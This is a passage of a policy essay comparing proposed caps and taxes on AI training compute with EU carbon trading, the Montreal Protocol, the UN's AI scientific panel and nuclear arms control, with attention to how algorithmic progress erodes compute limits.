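Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The slope c is how quickly the cost of cutting another unit rises as the cuts get deeper. The slope d is how quickly the harm from another unit rises as companies use more. A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than d, and worse if c is smaller.

For carbon dioxide, d is small over a single year. Warming depends on the total accumulated over decades, so a tonne emitted in a high-emission year does about as much damage as one emitted in a low-emission year. Many economists have favored carbon taxes for this reason. The EU chose a cap partly because a European tax needs the consent of every member state.

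For compute, d depends on the harm. The climate effects of data centers grow gradually, which favors a tax. The loss of tax revenue when AI replaces workers also grows gradually, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends research into "token taxes", surcharges on inference that customers would pay at the point of sale. But if a model becomes catastrophically dangerous once its training passes a certain scale, the harm rises very steeply at that point, and a cap is better. In that case, Weitzman's argument supports a cap on each training run more than a cap on total compute.

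A tax would also have to be very high to deter the largest developers. At the rental prices used earlier, a tax of 100 percent would add about $70 million to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a company that spends billions on chips could easily pay. Taxes designed for other purposes would hardly affect training. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so the tax would add less than 7 cents to its hourly rental price of around $2.

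The case for a cap also has a weakness, because the government would have to set the limit near the scale at which AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows what that scale is.

### How far the analogy holds

A carbon market works because companies can count tonnes of carbon dioxide. Compute looks even easier to count, since cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out. But a FLOP doesn't itself cause harm the way a tonne of carbon dioxide does. A tonne warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from one chimney or two, so a company gains nothing by splitting its emissions. A developer, though, could gain a lot by splitting one regulated training run into several that each fall below the threshold. Christoph lists this among the main problems his system would face.

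Carbon emissions and AI can both cause harm across borders. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so its effect on the climate is the same whichever country emitted it. An engineered virus or a cyberattack can also spread beyond the country where somebody used AI to create it. Other harms from AI, such as lost jobs and local pollution from power plants, fall mainly within one country, and its government can deal with them without a treaty.

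Free riding is a problem in both cases because a country bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else. If a country with 2 percent of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the other countries' cuts still help. But if the danger is a single catastrophic AI system, one country can cause the catastrophe by building it, even if every other country holds back. A country that ignores a climate agreement gets cheaper energy, while one that ignores a compute agreement might get a military advantage over the countries that comply. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge this objection to their own proposal, citing the US government's view that national security requires American leadership in AI.

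The same danger could also make cooperation easier. A government that believes an AI system would kill its own citizens has a selfish reason not to build it, whatever other countries do. Few governments have such a reason to cut emissions alone. This reason applies to AI only if governments accept the danger, and many currently don't.

Activity can also move to places without limits. Economists call it carbon leakage when a steelmaker leaves the EU to avoid buying permits, and Bornstein and Bedi warn of "AI leakage". The EU's responses show how hard leakage is to prevent. The EU gives out free permits, and in 2026 it began phasing in a border charge on imports such as steel. The charge encourages foreign companies to export finished goods instead, so the Commission wants to extend it to 180 products made with steel and aluminum, including washing machines, according to SteelOrbis. Fifteen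 member states also spent €6.9 billion in 2025 to compensate industries for higher electricity costs.

A border charge on compute would be harder to collect. A foreign company can sell a model's answers over the internet, and customs officers can't tell from an answer how much compute went into the model. Advertisements or software made with the model would be equivalent to the washing machines.

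However, governments can restrict the chips that AI developers need. A steelmaker that leaves Europe can build a furnace almost anywhere, but an AI developer that moves abroad still needs chips from the same few suppliers. Export controls, such as the American rule of November 2026, can apply to those chips even in data centers in other countries. Leakage is therefore a greater threat to a compute limit that one country adopts for its own companies than to one that the chip-producing countries enforce together.

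### A tonne stays the same, but a FLOP does not

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from an old power station or a new one. If a steelmaker finds a way to make twice as much steel per tonne of emissions, it can double its output under the same cap without doing more harm to the climate. The improvement also makes the cap cheaper to meet, so politicians may find it easier to lower it.

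Better algorithms, by contrast, weaken a compute cap, because developers can obey it and still reach the capability the government wanted to prevent.

This is a problem only when the aim is to limit capability. Bornstein and Bedi want companies to deliver the same AI services with less computation, so for them efficiency is the goal. They admire DeepSeek, which they say responded to American export controls by finding cheaper ways to train and run its models. If the controls did cause that progress, they did what a carbon market is meant to do, but they partly failed as a safety measure.

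Saving permits for later also has different effects under carbon and compute caps. In a carbon market, a company that saves a permit emits less now and more later, and the total doesn't change. Under a compute cap, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a permit for 10²⁴ FLOP saved for three years would allow as much capability as 27 such permits do today. A safety regulator would probably have to make unused permits expire.

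If algorithmic progress tripled the effective compute from the same hardware every year, a government would have to cut its compute cap by two thirds a year to keep effective compute constant. At the slowest published rate of progress, 1.6-fold a year, the annual cut would be 37.5 percent. The EU currently lowers its carbon cap each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline, the average number of permits issued annually from 2008 to 2012, rather than 4.3 percent of the previous year's cap.

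That baseline is about 1.95 billion permits, based on figures from the European Commission (2023). Two yearly cuts of 2.2 percent of it lowered the cap from 1,572 million permits in 2021 to 1,486 million in 2023, or 43 million per cut. A yearly cut of 4.3 percent is about 84 million permits, or roughly 6 percent of the 2024 cap. The table compares the EU's schedule with what a compute cap would need. It includes a one-off cut of 27 million permits in 2026, reported by Umweltbundesamt (2023), Germany's environment agency.

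| Years after the start | EU carbon cap, from 2024 | Compute cap at 1.6-fold progress | Compute cap at 3-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 94 | 63 | 33 |
| 2 | 86 | 39 | 11 |
| 3 | 80 | 24 | 4 |

Emissions covered by the EU's carbon market took about twenty years to halve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a compute cap would have to halve every seven or eight months to stay as strict as it was at the start.

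Even the EU's slower schedule has met political resistance. If that schedule continued after 2030, the cap would reach zero around 2040, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the yearly cut to 3.7 percent of the baseline from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036. Italy, Poland and other countries had pressed for relief for their industries, while Spain warned that a weaker market would punish companies that had invested early. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported a leaked compromise with further concessions. A government that had to take away two thirds of developers' compute every year would probably face much stronger opposition.

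A tax on compute, like a cap, weakens as algorithms improve. If each FLOP yields three times as much capability next year, a developer who pays $1 in tax to reach a given capability today would pay about 33 cents then. If progress continued at that pace, the government would have to triple the tax rate every year to maintain the deterrent.

Carbon policy also has an end point that compute policy lacks. A power company can replace coal with wind and still sell electricity, so emissions can approach zero. No source of computation is clean in this sense, because any chip that can train a harmless model can train a dangerous one. Christoph's multiplier is meant to create a cleaner kind of compute by rewarding safeguards, but its effect is limited if algorithms keep becoming more efficient. Moving from a multiplier of 1.5 to 0.8 lowers the weight on each FLOP by 47 percent. If algorithmic efficiency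 triples each year, seven months of progress would add enough capability per FLOP to offset that reduction.

### Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

Climate treaties have struggled partly because so many people and companies produce carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialized countries but none for developing ones, including China. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left the agreement twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

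The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has joined, production of CFCs has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

This was possible partly because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control production without inspecting every refrigerator. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, so those countries risked losing their supply. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help pay for the change.

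The chip supply chain looks much more like the CFC industry than the world's carbon emitters. A few companies control the crucial steps of production, and the finished chips are concentrated as well. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Together, the two countries produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide. A treaty that controlled chip production could therefore begin with a few governments, which could use the supply of chips to persuade others to join.

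The resemblance is much stronger in supply than in demand. DuPont had less reason to fight a ban on CFCs because it could sell the chemicals that replaced them, whereas chip makers would have nothing comparable to sell under a strict limit on AI chips. CFCs were also a small part of the economy and had little military value. Countries that expect advanced AI to decide who is richest or most powerful would give up much more by accepting a limit, so they have more reason to cheat or build their own supply.

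Existing stocks also matter more for chips than for CFCs. A can of hairspray is soon empty, but a chip can be used for years, and better algorithms make it more capable during that time. Controls on new chips would not cover those already in data centers. A kilogram of a given CFC destroys no more ozone today than it did in 1987, so the Montreal Protocol's limits never had to account for anything like algorithmic progress.

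### A scientific panel for AI

Climate negotiators rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. The United Nations now has an equivalent for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms and first met in March 2026. The panel published a *Preliminary Report* in July and plans a fuller one in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

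*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) compares the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its author, Tony Oweke, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. At the IPCC, governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The process takes six to seven years. The AI panel has to report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, with less scientific review.

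The annual schedule suits the subject because algorithms improve quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of more than 700 in six years, so a report on the IPCC's schedule would be badly out of date before the next one appeared. But the IPCC's slow process gives reviewers time to find mistakes and makes governments less likely to reject conclusions they have already approved.

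The AI panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is. Developing countries wanted a formal role in guiding it and more say in choosing its experts, but richer countries refused. Independence protects the panel from political pressure, but it may also make the panel easier for governments to ignore. The panel's independence from the AI industry is less certain, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also calls the resolution that created the panel vague because it didn't explain how the panel would set its rules. At the IPCC, a body of all member states sets them.

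A compute limit that adjusts to algorithmic progress would need an official estimate of that progress, which the panel would have difficulty providing. The panel summarizes existing research, and published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. According to The National, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters in July that the panel's members include a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus. No such consensus exists on the rate of algorithmic progress, and AI companies keep much of the relevant data private.

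The panel says governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The IPCC has faced a slower form of this problem. Its history also shows that good evidence isn't enough, since emissions kept rising for decades after its first report in 1990.

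### Is climate policy worth copying?

Environmental groups' complaints about the carbon market are among the best reasons to hesitate over a similar market for compute. The European Environmental Bureau's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) accuses the European Commission of rewarding polluters with a weaker cap and more free permits. The group, Europe's largest network of environmental organizations, says the market is only now beginning to change heavy industry, more than twenty years after its launch. It wants a stricter market and doesn't discuss AI. But if industrial lobbying can weaken an established carbon market, it might also weaken a new compute market, where the companies lobbying would be fewer and richer.

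Timing is a particular problem for Christoph, because he describes the next two to three years as a narrow window in which to set rules for AI, and the EU took fourteen years to start withdrawing its surplus permits. He accepts that carbon markets took years to calibrate and replies that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That reply is reasonable for harms that build up slowly, because a government can correct an early mistake by cutting faster later. It is weaker if the mistake allows somebody to build a model whose release nobody can reverse.

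Negotiating the total could take years too. The commentary *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this will be the hardest part of the plan to agree on, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits between countries. Equal shares per person would favor China and India, while shares based on existing chips would favor the United States. Kyoto's negotiators had a similar argument and settled it by exempting developing countries from limits, but a compute treaty could hardly exempt China.

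Arms control offers a different model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores institutions based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. These institutions suit dangers in which a single violation matters, and they rely on inspecting a scarce material instead of pricing it. But, like carbon limits, they control a steadier quantity than compute. IAEA inspectors have for decades used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb.
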